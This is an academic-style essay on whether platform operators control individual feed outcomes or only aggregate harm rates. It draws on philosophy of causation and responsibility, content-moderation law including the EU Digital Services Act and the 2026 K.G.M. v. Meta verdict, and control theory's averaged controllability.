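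Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, finds two faults. To see one of them, suppose a pigeon pecks at anything red, and scientists draw one disk at random from a box that holds a crimson disk and a blue one. They draw the crimson disk and the pigeon pecks. If the disk had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and the pigeon would not have pecked. Being crimson therefore meets both conditions for a difference-maker, although only the redness mattered. The feed has the same problem. If the only alternative to today's exact pattern was the pattern under the old threshold, the exact pattern also counts as a difference-maker, including the details that had no effect.

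The other fault is that the verdicts depend heavily on how many situations count as relevantly similar, and Jäger finds nothing in ordinary usage or in theory to fix the number. Jäger therefore proposes a different test, borrowed in part from Stephen Yablo. A cause must be *required*, so that the effect would not have occurred if only some less specific version of the cause had, and it must be *enough*, so that no more specific version is required. This test resolves the pigeon case. It also implies, as Kim held, that a property and its realiser never both cause the same effect, but it allows the higher-level property to be the cause.

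Vaassen (2022), in *Halfway Proportionality*, thinks that both sides of the debate about fit exaggerate and that at least half of the proportionality requirement deserves to be taken seriously. McDonald (2020), in *Strong Proportionality and Causal Claims*, records the complaint that one can meet the requirement too easily by choosing which values a variable may take. People who design company dashboards routinely make this kind of choice.

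Kim also appealed to intuition, but the evidence on people's intuitions is against him. In *Experiments on Causal Exclusion*, Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo told 68 people about fictional plants that give lizards a harmless artery condition, or about fictional rocks that bounce. Some participants read that all the plants were made of one kind of molecule, and others that there were two kinds, each working by its own mechanism. They then chose whether a particular plant had caused the condition because of the kind of plant it was or because of its molecules. If Kim is right about ordinary thinking, people should favour the molecules when there are two kinds, but they showed no significant preference in that case. They clearly favoured the molecules only when there was one kind. Across three experiments, people were willing to count both levels as causes. The samples were small and recruited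 online, and intuitions don't settle metaphysics, but an opponent of aggregate control can't claim that common sense is on Kim's side.

### Whose mechanism picked the video?

A falling branch causes damage without controlling anything, so the critic may do better to ask about agency rather than causation. Fischer and Ravizza set two conditions for guidance control. First, the mechanism from which a person acts must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in an intelligible pattern, and there must be at least one possible case in which it acts on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. Second, the mechanism must be the person's own, meaning she has taken responsibility for it, which involves seeing herself as a source of effects in the world and as a fair target of praise and blame. Fischer and Ravizza were writing about people and made no claim about feeds.

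Suppose somebody beat Ana up last year. That is an excellent reason not to show her a beating, but the model that scores items for her feed can't consider it. The model responds only to the ways the attack affects her behaviour. If she taps "not interested" on similar videos, the model's estimates for such videos change and their scores drop. If the attack doesn't affect her behaviour, the model doesn't respond to it. If she lingers on violent videos because they alarm her, the model may show her more of them. Because the model doesn't respond to the reason itself and hasn't taken responsibility for anything, it doesn't have guidance control over her feed.

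A chatbot does better on one half. Ana can type that she was attacked last year, in many different phrasings, and its replies will usually take account of it. It is much harder to say whether the chatbot could take responsibility for its own mechanism, and an operator who claimed that it could would be transferring blame to it as well as control.

A driver who changes gear out of habit still controls the car, and the habit gives way when something is wrong because the driver is there to notice. The model may be the mechanism through which the operator acts, as habit is for the driver, but nobody was there to notice a problem at 8.15 on Tuesday.

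By contrast, staff proposed the weights, could hear reasons against them, including moral ones, and could change them, as someone at X apparently did four times with the weight on "not interested". If staff also accept that people may fairly praise or blame them for the result, the process that sets the weights meets both conditions.

The remaining question is how setting a weight is linked to what appears on a phone. For consequences in the outside world, Fischer and Ravizza add a second stage: the process leading from the agent's act to the event must be sensitive to the act, so that the event would not have occurred if she had acted differently and no new outside cause had intervened. The harm rate easily meets this condition. Ana's video also meets it, because a threshold of 0.8 would have stopped the video, and this is awkward for the critic. But nearly every outcome this far removed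 from the operator's act meets the condition. A small change to any weight reorders millions of feeds, so by this test the operator would have guidance control over the order of Ana's posts and over the advertisement beside the fourth one.

In one of Fischer and Ravizza's cases, a missile is flying towards Washington, and Joan can deflect it only onto another part of the city. They deny that she is responsible for the city's being hit, since she can't prevent that, although she can affect which district is hit. The operator has the opposite kind of control. It can greatly affect how many people are harmed, but with a threshold alone it can't choose which ones. Its staff set the threshold for reasons about totals. Ana's history is not among those reasons, and no fact about her alone would have led them to choose another number. If guidance control over *her* outcome means that a mechanism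 responds to reasons concerning her, the operator lacks it, although it has guidance control over the rate.

### Control of the system or of each decision

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven built on guidance control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) to develop an account of control that could apply when no human decides at the moment of action. They proposed two necessary conditions. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between a person and the effect. *Tracing* requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person who designs or uses it, and who understands both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them to account for what it does.

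Both conditions apply to a system, and neither requires a human to approve each decision. Tracing can succeed if an engineer knows how the filter behaves and knows that people may blame her for it, even if she has never heard of Ana.

Controlling an average may not satisfy the tracking condition, because the relevant reasons can depend on an individual's circumstances. Suppose Ana has seen forty violent items this week and nothing in the system reacts to her count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not discuss this case, but on what seems a fair reading of their condition, the system fails to track a relevant reason, whatever its average. An operator could fix this without anyone looking at Ana's feed, for example with a rule that tightens the filter for any user whose count passes five. The tracking condition therefore requires rules that respond to individual cases, which is more than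 control of a rate but less than control of each outcome.

The British organisation Article 36, which brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate over autonomous weapons in 2013, asked for such control over individual attacks. This focus on individual attacks follows the law of armed conflict, which requires those who plan an attack to judge whether the target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

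The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots might one day follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do. Suppose he is right, and an autonomous weapon mistakenly hits civilians in 1 of every 1,000 engagements, compared with 10 for soldiers. A commander who deploys it in place of soldiers cuts the error rate by 90 percent. Someone who wants control over individual attacks can welcome that reduction and still object that no person judged the attack in question.

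But the term "individual attack" is ambiguous. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which leaves unclear whether a drone that circles for six hours and destroys thirty vehicles has made one attack or thirty. If that counts as one attack, a human who approves it controls a batch of strikes, and the demand for control over individual attacks moves partway back towards control over the aggregate. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states limit how long, how widely and on what scale such weapons operate, partly so that a human can exercise judgement over a specific attack. United States policy instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without specifying whether that judgement must cover each strike or a group of them.

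The weapons debate shows that it is coherent to demand control over each case and that serious people do so, but it doesn't establish that feeds need such control. The demand is strong for weapons because a killing is irreversible and there is a legal duty to weigh each attack. Showing someone a violent video, in one of 100 million views that day, is much less serious. A chatbot's reply to somebody who is thinking of suicide is much closer to the weapons case.

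### What a falling rate does not answer

Suppose Ana complains about the beating and the operator replies that the harm rate has halved. The reply may be true and impressive, but it doesn't seem to answer her complaint. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), gives one explanation. Roughly, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject every principle that allowed it. On this view, we compare individuals' objections one against one, and we don't add up many small benefits to different people to outweigh one person's serious loss.

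None of the philosophers in this debate writes about feeds, so the applications below are not theirs. In the earlier example, the 50,000 users under 18 receive 20,000 of the 100,000 daily rule-breaking views. The operator can choose between two filters that would each cut the daily total to 50,000 views.

| | Under-18s, views a day | Adults, views a day | Per under-18, a year | Per adult, a year |
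|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter | 20,000 | 80,000 | 146 | 31 |
| Filter A spares only adults | 20,000 | 30,000 | 146 | 12 |
| Filter B halves both | 10,000 | 40,000 | 73 | 15 |

The harm rate is 0.05% under either filter, so the chart doesn't show the difference between them. A fifteen-year-old can object that filter A leaves her with 73 more of these items a year than filter B would, while an adult would see at most about four more a year under B. If we compare their objections one against one, the operator ought to choose B, and can't defend A by saying that it halved the rate. This conclusion doesn't depend on any difficult question about risk, because the operator can see in advance which group will do badly.

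The question is difficult when everybody faces the same risk and somebody is bound to lose. Johann Frick's "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015) considers a million children who will all die of a virus unless they get a vaccine. Vaccine 1 will certainly save every child but leave each with a limp for life. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. If we choose Vaccine 2, about a thousand children will almost certainly die, and each of them would have been far better off with a limp.

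Frick defends Vaccine 2. If there were only one child, we would choose it for that child's sake, since a tiny risk of death is worth taking to avoid a certain disability. Adding more children with the same prospects gives none of them a new objection. This is the *ex ante* view, on which we judge a person's complaint by the prospects a policy gave them beforehand. Frick contrasts Vaccine 3, which is certain to save 999,000 children unharmed and to fail a thousand whom we can already identify. Those thousand have a decisive complaint, although the number of deaths is about the same as with Vaccine 2.

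Others take the *ex post* view, which judges by results. Sophia Reibetanz argued in "Contractualism and Aggregation" (1998) that if we know a principle will leave someone badly harmed, that person has a complaint based on the full harm, even if nobody can yet say who it will be. Michael Otsuka's "Risking Life and Limb" (2015) likewise opposes discounting a victim's complaint merely because we can't tell beforehand who the victim will be. The usual worry about this view is that it forbids too much. It would seem to rule out air travel, for example, because aeroplanes will sooner or later kill someone on the ground, and that person's loss outweighs any one passenger's convenience. Scanlon at first refused to discount complaints by probability but later moved towards the ex ante view.

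If all users are alike, the ex ante view gives Ana little ground to object to the lower threshold, which halved everyone's risk, including hers. On the ex post view, she can still ask why the operator stopped at 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 would have removed more violent videos but also more harmless ones, so her distress has to be weighed against the annoyance of an author whose harmless post was removed. Her complaint might outweigh the author's, and the next victim's might then justify lowering the threshold again, until the operator removed almost everything violent or nearly violent, including news footage. That seems to me too strict for feeds, though less clearly so for the worst material.

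Frick's view constrains operators more than it first appears to, because he requires an agent to be able to justify each step of a plan to each person at the time of taking it. Consider a lottery that picks a few people for deadly medical experiments that will save many more. It improves everyone's chances beforehand, yet carrying it out would be monstrous. Frick's requirement rules it out because, once the lottery has picked someone, she no longer stands to benefit, so the agent can't justify the experiment to her by pointing to her improved chances.

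A feed keeps choosing items for each user over time. On Monday, Ana may be one of a million users who face equal risks. By Friday, the operator has records of showing her forty violent items, and the forty-first is no longer a fair draw from a lottery that was in her interest to join. So even on the ex ante view, an operator with such records can't use Monday's odds to justify what it shows her on Friday.

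None of this implies that the operator lacks control. In complaining, Ana assumes that it could have set a different threshold or written a better rule. She objects to its use of the harm rate as an answer to her. In 1998 Scanlon instead used probability as a guide to how much care an agent must take to avoid causing harm. If that is right, the operator owes Ana an account of the precautions it took on behalf of people in her position, and the harm rate is at most one piece of evidence about those precautions.

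## The view that operators answer for rates and rules, and what the law asks

An operator can hardly justify each of 100 million daily views to Ana or anyone else. A middle position therefore asks it to answer for what its staff decide: the rules, the error rates those rules will produce in use, and who bears the errors. Its supporters, many of them lawyers, mostly write about content moderation, which means deciding which posts a platform removes, demotes or labels.

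### Errors as a design choice

The main statement of this view is legal scholar Evelyn Douek's *Governing Online Speech* (2021), which begins with the scale of content moderation. Facebook acted against more than 105 million items in the last quarter of 2020, or about 1.1 million a day, excluding spam and fake accounts. If only 1% of those decisions were wrong, Facebook made about 11,000 mistakes a day, not counting harmful posts it left up.

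Automating moderation changes which errors occur but doesn't eliminate them. Software that compares uploads with a database of banned material will miss altered copies and will flag news reports that reuse the footage. People uploaded at least 800 visually distinct versions of the 2019 Christchurch massacre video to Facebook. Software that predicts whether a new post breaks a rule is easier to fool. Without better software, an operator can usually catch more bad posts only by also removing more good ones.

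So somebody has to decide in advance which mistakes to prefer across the whole platform. In March 2020 Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks to stop profiteering. Its systems then hampered volunteers who were sewing masks for hospital staff, while some scammers' advertisements kept running. Critics treated both as failures. Douek thinks the useful questions are how many volunteers Facebook should have been willing to block to stop most of the scammers quickly, and whether its software was good enough to allow a better trade-off.

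Even screening for child sexual abuse images involves this choice. Cloudflare, which provides security and other services to websites, offered its customers a tool that checks uploads against known abuse images, and let each site set how close a match had to be. A tool that requires a very close match misses real abuse images, while one that accepts a loose match flags innocent pictures and may overwhelm the people who investigate reports.

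Courts make similar choices, though less openly. No legal system guarantees a correct verdict, and the burden of proof in criminal trials lets some guilty people go free so that fewer innocent people are convicted. American free speech law likewise protects some harmful speech to avoid punishing speech that deserves protection.

Douek sees that companies could use this argument as an excuse. In August 2020 Facebook left up a militia's page that called on people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. Mark Zuckerberg called it an "operational mistake", and taken alone it could have been one. It later emerged that users had reported an event on the page 455 times, 66 per cent of all the event reports Facebook received that day. An operator that wants credit for a low error rate therefore has to publish it, along with enough information about its systems for outsiders to tell bad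 luck from neglect. Some error rates may also be too high to accept. Douek suggests that violent livestreams might be so harmful, and so hard to catch in time, that platforms should not offer live video so widely.

This approach addresses part of the complaint about filter A, which halved the harm rate by protecting only adults. Anyone who checked how the errors were distributed would see this immediately and could hold the operator responsible for it without examining any individual child's feed.

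Douek's later article, *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), applies the argument to regulators. Lawmakers tend to picture moderation as a series of small trials, so they give users notice, reasons and a right of appeal. Douek calls the result "accountability theatre", because the decisions that matter come earlier, when staff design the systems. She gave an example in an interview with Justin Hendrix for *The Sunday Show* (2022). Facebook's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its moderation decisions, had received about twenty appeals from people who wanted their own posts restored for every appeal to take down someone else's. This is presumably because people care more about their own posts, not because Facebook is twenty times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up. A company that learned from appeals alone would hear mostly from people whose own posts had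 been removed.

The argument from scale shows that no operator can promise to get every decision right. It is a much weaker reason not to correct the wrong decisions that people report to the operator, because there are far fewer of those.

### A remedy in one's own case

Kate Klonick, one of the scholars whose work Douek criticised, makes roughly this reply in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023). She spends most of the paper denying that scholars ever held the simple picture Douek attacks. Her more important point here is that single decisions and appeals are parts of the system, so anyone who takes systems seriously must care whether they work. She agrees that appeals often come too late and offer too little, but she sees no reason to choose between appeals and reform of the whole system. She worries that presenting them as alternatives will undo procedural protections that advocates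 fought hard to win. She also distrusts Douek's proposal that a government agency oversee the quality of moderation.

The Kenosha case partly supports Klonick. The 455 reports were individual complaints, and without them nobody could have shown that the failure was systemic. Complaints are a good way to learn that a system is failing but a poor way to measure how often it errs, as the twenty-to-one ratio shows.

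People also want a remedy for its own sake. Suppose the stricter filter wrongly removes 10,000 harmless posts a day, users appeal 500 of the removals, and the operator restores all 500 posts. Wrong removals have fallen by only 5 per cent, and a slightly better classifier could easily reduce them by more. But a shopkeeper who lost her account last week, and whose customers can no longer find her, needs somebody to look at her case, and the better classifier does nothing for her.

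Appeals suit authors because an operator can restore a removed post, but it can't undo the harm of a video that Ana has already watched. *Reimagining Social Media Governance* (2021) similarly criticises platforms for concentrating on removing content and accounts while overlooking the people who experience harm, and it proposes a shift towards recognising and repairing that harm. For a viewer, repair might mean an apology, a changed setting or money. Claims for money fall under tort law, which lets one person sue another for an injury.

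### Both descriptions in the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, combines the two approaches by imposing duties about both the whole service and single decisions.

| Article | What the operator must do | What the duty concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of its automated moderation | A rate |
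| 34 | Assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning and use of the service, including its recommender system | The service as a whole |
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | The service as a whole |
| 17 | Give a user specific reasons when it removes or demotes their content or suspends their account | One decision |
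| 20 | Let users complain for at least six months afterwards, and not leave the answer to software alone | One decision |
| 21 | Engage with a certified outside body if the user takes the dispute there; the body's decision does not bind either side | One decision |

Articles 34 and 35 bind only the largest services, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The risks they cover include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. An operator has to weigh how severe and how probable each risk is, which is close to what Douek asks for. She is much less keen on the individual rights, which she told Hendrix would prove "very illusory". She doubted that a six-month window for appeals over a Facebook post was worth much, since people will have moved on by then.

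Neither half quite covers what this reference calls an individual outcome. If Ana reports the video of the beating as illegal and the operator leaves it up, she can complain under Article 20 and then go to an outside body. If the operator removes the video, its author receives reasons. Both procedures are about whether the video may stay on the platform, and nobody has to explain to Ana why the system showed it to her. Article 27 obliges the operator to describe the main parameters of its recommender system to everyone. Article 38 obliges the largest services to offer at least one feed that does not use profiling, so she can switch to another system, but she gets no explanation of the forty violent items that the first one showed her.

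The duties about individual decisions have had some effect. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court held that X had breached Article 17 of the Act when it restricted the visibility of Danny Mekić's account without giving him proper reasons. According to the European Commission, outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. Users choose which decisions to dispute, so this figure doesn't show how often platforms err overall. It does suggest that many people who appeal have a point, which Douek's argument had left open.

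In October 2025 the Commission also preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had made it needlessly hard to report illegal content, and that their appeals did not let users explain themselves or supply evidence. (A preliminary finding is a formal accusation, which the company may answer before any decision.) The appeals procedure applies to every user, so in that complaint the Commission was examining a rule to protect individual rights.

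The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, had little to do with either half. The Commission objected to the way X sold its blue checkmarks, to its archive of advertisements and to the obstacles it put in the way of researchers seeking public data. Those obstacles matter indirectly, because outsiders who can't get data can't check an operator's rates.

In July 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Temu, an online marketplace, had based its risk assessment on general information about its industry instead of on its own site. Investigators had bought products as ordinary shoppers would, and concluded that a customer was very likely to come across goods that broke the rules, including some baby toys and small electronics. Because they were estimating a frequency from a sample, they did not need to find an injured customer.

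In February 2026 the Commission found, again provisionally, that TikTok had not properly assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender could harm users' well-being, and that it had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. It suggested that TikTok might have to change the basic design of the service, for example by switching off infinite scroll after a time. In January the Commission had opened an investigation into whether X had assessed the risks of its chatbot Grok before deploying it, and had widened an older inquiry to cover X's move to a recommender based on Grok.

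Under Articles 34 and 35, the Commission does not have to prove that any of these features hurt a particular person, but a court that awards damages has to link the design to harm suffered by a specific person.

### What the Los Angeles jury decided

On 25 March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles made that connection for a 20-year-old woman whom the court papers call K.G.M. She sued Meta (for Instagram), Google (for YouTube), TikTok and Snap, saying that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

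Under American law, the case depended on how the harm was described. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so Meta argued that if anything had hurt K.G.M., it was the content. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to end the case on that ground. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), she reasoned that infinite scroll may have driven K.G.M. to keep watching content that proved harmful, and that a company can still be liable for harm from the scrolling feature itself.

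The judge made the same distinction in the jury instructions, which Calvert (2026) quotes in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling*. Jurors could not hold a company liable for allowing users' content to appear or for "recommending any third-party content" to the plaintiff. They could hold it liable only if its negligent design or operation of the platform was a substantial factor in causing her harm. What Instagram recommended to K.G.M. on a given evening is an individual outcome, so the jury could not base liability on it.

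The jury answered yes to all seven questions in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta. Five of the questions mention no individual. They ask whether Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, whether it knew or should have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors, whether it knew or should have known that users would not realise this, whether it failed to warn them adequately, and whether a reasonable operator would have given a warning. The other two ask whether the negligence and the failure to warn were each "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M." The form for YouTube opens the same way.

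None of the seven questions on the form concerned a rate. The jury held Meta to account for a design, as the middle view recommends, but only because the design had injured a particular person. Calvert goes further and says the jury found that the content did not cause her harm, but the form did not include that question. The most one can infer is that the jurors thought the design did enough harm to hold Meta responsible.

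The jurors awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* reports that they assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to Google. The *Verdict Form* on damages requires the two companies' shares to add up to 100 and has no line for anything else in the plaintiff's life, so the 70 per cent is not a finding that Instagram caused 70 per cent of her depression.

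Both companies asked for a new trial, and Kuhl refused on 9 June. Godoy, reporting for Reuters, quotes Kuhl's ruling that the jury had "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design features harmed K.G.M., regardless of the content she found there. Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the verdict could influence thousands of similar lawsuits. The appeal will probably depend on whether the court accepts the distinction between a feature and the content it delivers. Infinite scroll would not harm anyone without content, so a critic can fairly ask how a jury could separate the two in one person's history. Meta and Snap went before another jury at the end of October over claims that they harmed teenagers, as Euronews' *Meta and Snap in court again over social media's harms*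 (2026) reports. CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction* (2026) describes allegations much like K.G.M.'s, including the one about endless scrolling.

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. The state itself was the plaintiff, and it did not have to show how Meta's conduct had affected any particular resident. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026) gives the penalty as $5,000 per violation, $375 million in all, which implies 75,000 violations.

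### Can it cause harm, and did it harm her?

In cases about drugs, chemicals and now software, lawyers distinguish general causation, which is whether a kind of exposure can cause a kind of harm, from specific causation, which is whether it caused the plaintiff's harm. A study of thousands of people can settle the first question without settling the second.

According to the *Minute Order*, K.G.M.'s expert witness, Bagot, concluded that certain YouTube features, including autoplay, could cause the type of mental harm K.G.M. alleged. K.G.M. testified that autoplay had contributed to her addiction, and that social media had contributed to her anxiety and depression. Kuhl called causation a critical question and left it to the jury.

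Some American courts have tried to get from the general to the specific by arithmetic. Suppose that 12 per cent of teenagers become depressed when their feed has infinite scroll, and 8 per cent of otherwise similar teenagers do when it doesn't. The relative risk, RR, is 12/8, or 1.5. Of every 12 depressed teenagers in the first group, 8 would have been depressed anyway and 4 would not. The probability that the feature caused a given teenager's depression is then

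(RR − 1) / RR = 0.5 / 1.5, or about one in three.

A plaintiff in a civil case must usually show that her claim is more likely true than not, so a probability of one in three is not enough. The formula gives a probability above one half only when the relative risk exceeds 2. In 1995, a federal appeals court applied that test under California law and ruled against families who blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for birth defects.

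The arithmetic assumes that nothing else is known about the plaintiff, and it ignores anyone whose depression came sooner or grew worse because of the feature. An experiment can show that 4 in 100 users were harmed without showing which 4. The arithmetic also has strange consequences. If a million teenagers used the feed in the example, infinite scroll would have caused 40,000 cases of depression, yet all 120,000 depressed users would lose in court. If the relative risk were 2.5, every depressed user would win, including the 40 per cent whom the feature did not harm.

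In 1984, the legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed solving this by letting each of the 120,000 recover a third of their losses. The company would then pay for 40,000 cases in total, which is the number it caused. The total would be correct, but every plaintiff would get too little or too much. Courts have mostly declined to go that far. Still, the example shows that duties like those in Articles 34 and 35 are useful because a regulator can act on the 40,000 cases without having to identify them.

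California's "substantial factor" test sets a lower bar for a plaintiff than the arithmetic does. The factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. This weakens one objection that Calvert collects from the verdict's critics, that K.G.M. was exposed to domestic abuse as a young child. The abuse may well have made her more vulnerable, and Instagram could still have been a substantial factor in what followed. Another objection is that most children who use social media do not suffer severe problems, but that rate is weak evidence about what caused hers. Most smokers never get lung cancer, yet smoking causes most cases of it. The harder doubt is whether a jury can reliably judge, from one person's life, what would have happened without a feature she used for years, given everything else that happened to her.

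### Knowing that somebody will be hurt

An operator that keeps a harmful design may be certain that it will hurt people without knowing whom. "Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed" (2012), by the legal scholar Kenneth Simons, distinguishes individualised knowledge, which is awareness that one's act is highly likely to harm a particular person, from statistical knowledge, which is awareness that one's activity is highly likely to harm someone. A company that starts a large construction project knows that some workers will probably be injured, and a manufacturer that sells a useful but dangerous tool to millions knows that some users probably will be. The law usually regards such people as far less culpable than someone who knowingly injures a particular person, and often as not culpable at all. Simons defends the distinction, with qualifications, though he finds the reasons for it harder to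 state than one might expect.

One reason is scale. Suppose each worker at a well-run building company has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying at work in a year. With 10 workers, the chance that somebody dies is about 0.1 per cent. With 50,000 workers at the same risk, it is over 99 per cent. The larger company is almost certain to cause a death, yet its workers are just as safe as the smaller company's. If near-certainty of harm were enough to make a killing knowing, a careful company would start to kill knowingly just by hiring more workers.

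American tort law draws a similar line. A person who knows with substantial certainty that an act will cause harm can be liable for an intentional wrong, which is more serious than negligence. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, advises courts to apply that rule only when the harm will fall on a particular victim, or on someone in a small class of potential victims within a localised area. The operator in the running example knows that about 50,000 rule-breaking views will occur tomorrow, but a million users scattered across a country are not a small class, and neither are the 50,000 who are under 18.

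Statistical knowledge can still support punishment. California allows punitive damages for a willful and conscious disregard of the safety "of others", who need not be people the defendant could name. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a court of appeal upheld such damages for a boy who was unknown to Ford and was badly burned in one of its Pintos. There was evidence that Ford knew the fuel tank was dangerous and had decided that fixing it cost too much. Kuhl reasoned similarly in K.G.M.'s case. *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a statement by K.G.M.'s law firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center, quotes Kuhl's ruling that substantial evidence supported the punitive damages because it showed a conscious disregard for the safety of Meta's "minor users". The punitive damages therefore rested on Meta's disregard for a group, although it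 was liable for one person's injury.

The line between the two kinds of knowledge also depends on the length of the period. At the lower threshold, Ana will probably see nothing that breaks the rules tomorrow, but if she is an average user, the chance that she sees nothing for a whole year is about one in 80 million. An operator can therefore be practically sure that she, like almost every other regular user, will see something that breaks its rules within a year. It doesn't follow that the operator knowingly harms her, since most such views probably do no lasting damage. But although it can reasonably say it could not have known that she would see such content on a particular day, that is a poor answer for a whole year.

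## Steering an average without steering its members

Control theory is the branch of mathematics and engineering that studies how far someone can steer a system by choosing its inputs. It has exact definitions for the two abilities that the philosophers and lawyers distinguish between, moving a total and settling one person's case. With these definitions, one can prove that an operator may be able to set an average to any value and still be unable to do the same for the individual values that make it up.

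### States, outputs and ranks

The simplest systems in the theory are linear. Let x be a list of n numbers that describes the system at a given moment (its *state*), and let u be the input, or list of inputs, that somebody chooses. Then

x′ = Ax + Bu

where x′ is the rate at which the state is changing. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how the inputs push it. The system is *state controllable* if, for any starting state, any target state and any length of time, some input takes it from the start to the target in that time. This is true exactly when

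rank [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] = n.

The columns of B are the directions in which the inputs push the state directly. The columns of AB, A²B and so on are the directions in which the system's dynamics then carry those pushes. The rank is the number of independent directions among all these columns, so the condition requires the direct and indirect pushes together to cover all n directions. For example, the state of a trolley on a track is its position and speed. A motor pushes only the speed, but speed changes position, so a single motor can bring the trolley to any position at any speed.

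Often only a few quantities matter. If we write them as y = Cx, where y is a list of r numbers, we can require that the input be able to bring y to any value and ignore the rest of the state. Sato (2025), in *Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention*, sets out this weaker notion, *output controllability*, and its test:

rank [CB, CAB, …, CAⁿ⁻¹B] = r.

An average is an output of this kind. Suppose the state is the daily minutes of a million users. C is a single row in which every entry is one millionth, and r is 1. The operator can control the average if at least one number in the second matrix is nonzero, whereas controlling the state requires a million independent directions.

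### Two users and one lever

Suppose Ana and Ben are the only users and the operator has one lever. Moving it by u immediately and permanently changes Ana's daily minutes by 3u and Ben's by −u. The average changes by (3u − u)/2 = u, so the operator can reach any average it wants. To raise the average by five minutes, it sets u = 5. Ana then spends 15 more minutes a day and Ben 5 fewer.

The operator can't give both of them five more minutes, because Ana's increase requires u = 5/3 and Ben's requires u = −5. In the notation above, A is zero, B is the column (3, −1) and C is the row (½, ½). CB is 1, so the operator can control the average. But AB is zero, so B and AB give only one independent direction, and controlling both people's minutes requires two. Every outcome the operator can produce lies on one line, where Ben loses a minute for every three that Ana gains.

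In Kenny's card example, somebody could bring about "red or black" but could not choose which. Here the operator can bring about either result, but not both together.

Suppose the operator cares about each user's distance from +5 and not only about the average. The sum of the squared distances is smallest at u = 1, which gives Ana +3 and Ben −1. The sum is then 40, compared with 50 if the operator does nothing and 200 at u = 5, which puts the average exactly on target.

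Now let the lever change Ana's minutes by 3u and Ben's by −3u. Each of them responds strongly, and the operator could bring either one to any number of minutes, but the average never moves. Two further cases complete the picture:

| Effect on Ana, effect on Ben | Can it bring either user, taken alone, to +5? | Can it bring the average to +5? | Can it bring both to +5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3u, −u | Yes | Yes | No |
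| 3u, −3u | Yes | No | No |
| 3u, 0 | Only Ana | Yes | No |
| 3u, 3u | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second and third rows show that an operator may be able to steer each user separately but not the average, or steer the average even when one user does not respond at all. Only the strongest ability, putting Ana and Ben wherever the operator likes at the same time, also guarantees control over their average.

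Control over an average can fail to give control over its members even when all of them respond in the same direction. *Averaged controllability for Random Evolution Partial Differential Equations* (Lü and Zuazua, 2015) considers two systems that start in the same state and respond to one input, the second twice as strongly as the first. An input can bring their average to zero, but it can't bring both systems to zero unless they started there, because that would require equal effects on both, and the second effect is always double the first. For example, if Ana and Ben are each six minutes above a limit and an input changes their minutes by u and 2u, then u = −4 brings the average to the limit but leaves Ana two minutes over it and Ben two minutes under.

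### One input, many different systems

Enrique Zuazua, a mathematician who works on control, gave the general definition. Zuazua (2014), in *Averaged control*, considers a family of systems labelled by a parameter ν:

x′(t, ν) = A(ν)x(t, ν) + B(ν)u(t).

Each member has its own A and B, but all receive the same input u(t). For a feed, ν would identify the user and u would be the operator's setting. Zuazua instead had in mind a single system whose true ν is unknown, and an input that would perform well on average over the possible values of ν, but the mathematics is the same.

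The family is *averaged controllable* if some common input can bring the average of the states to any target in a given time. If N is the number of variables in each member's state, this is true exactly when

rank [∫B(ν)dν, ∫A(ν)B(ν)dν, ∫A(ν)²B(ν)dν, …] = N.

The integrals are averages over the members. If all the members share the same A, only the average of B matters. For Ana and Ben that average is 1 in the first example and 0 in the second.

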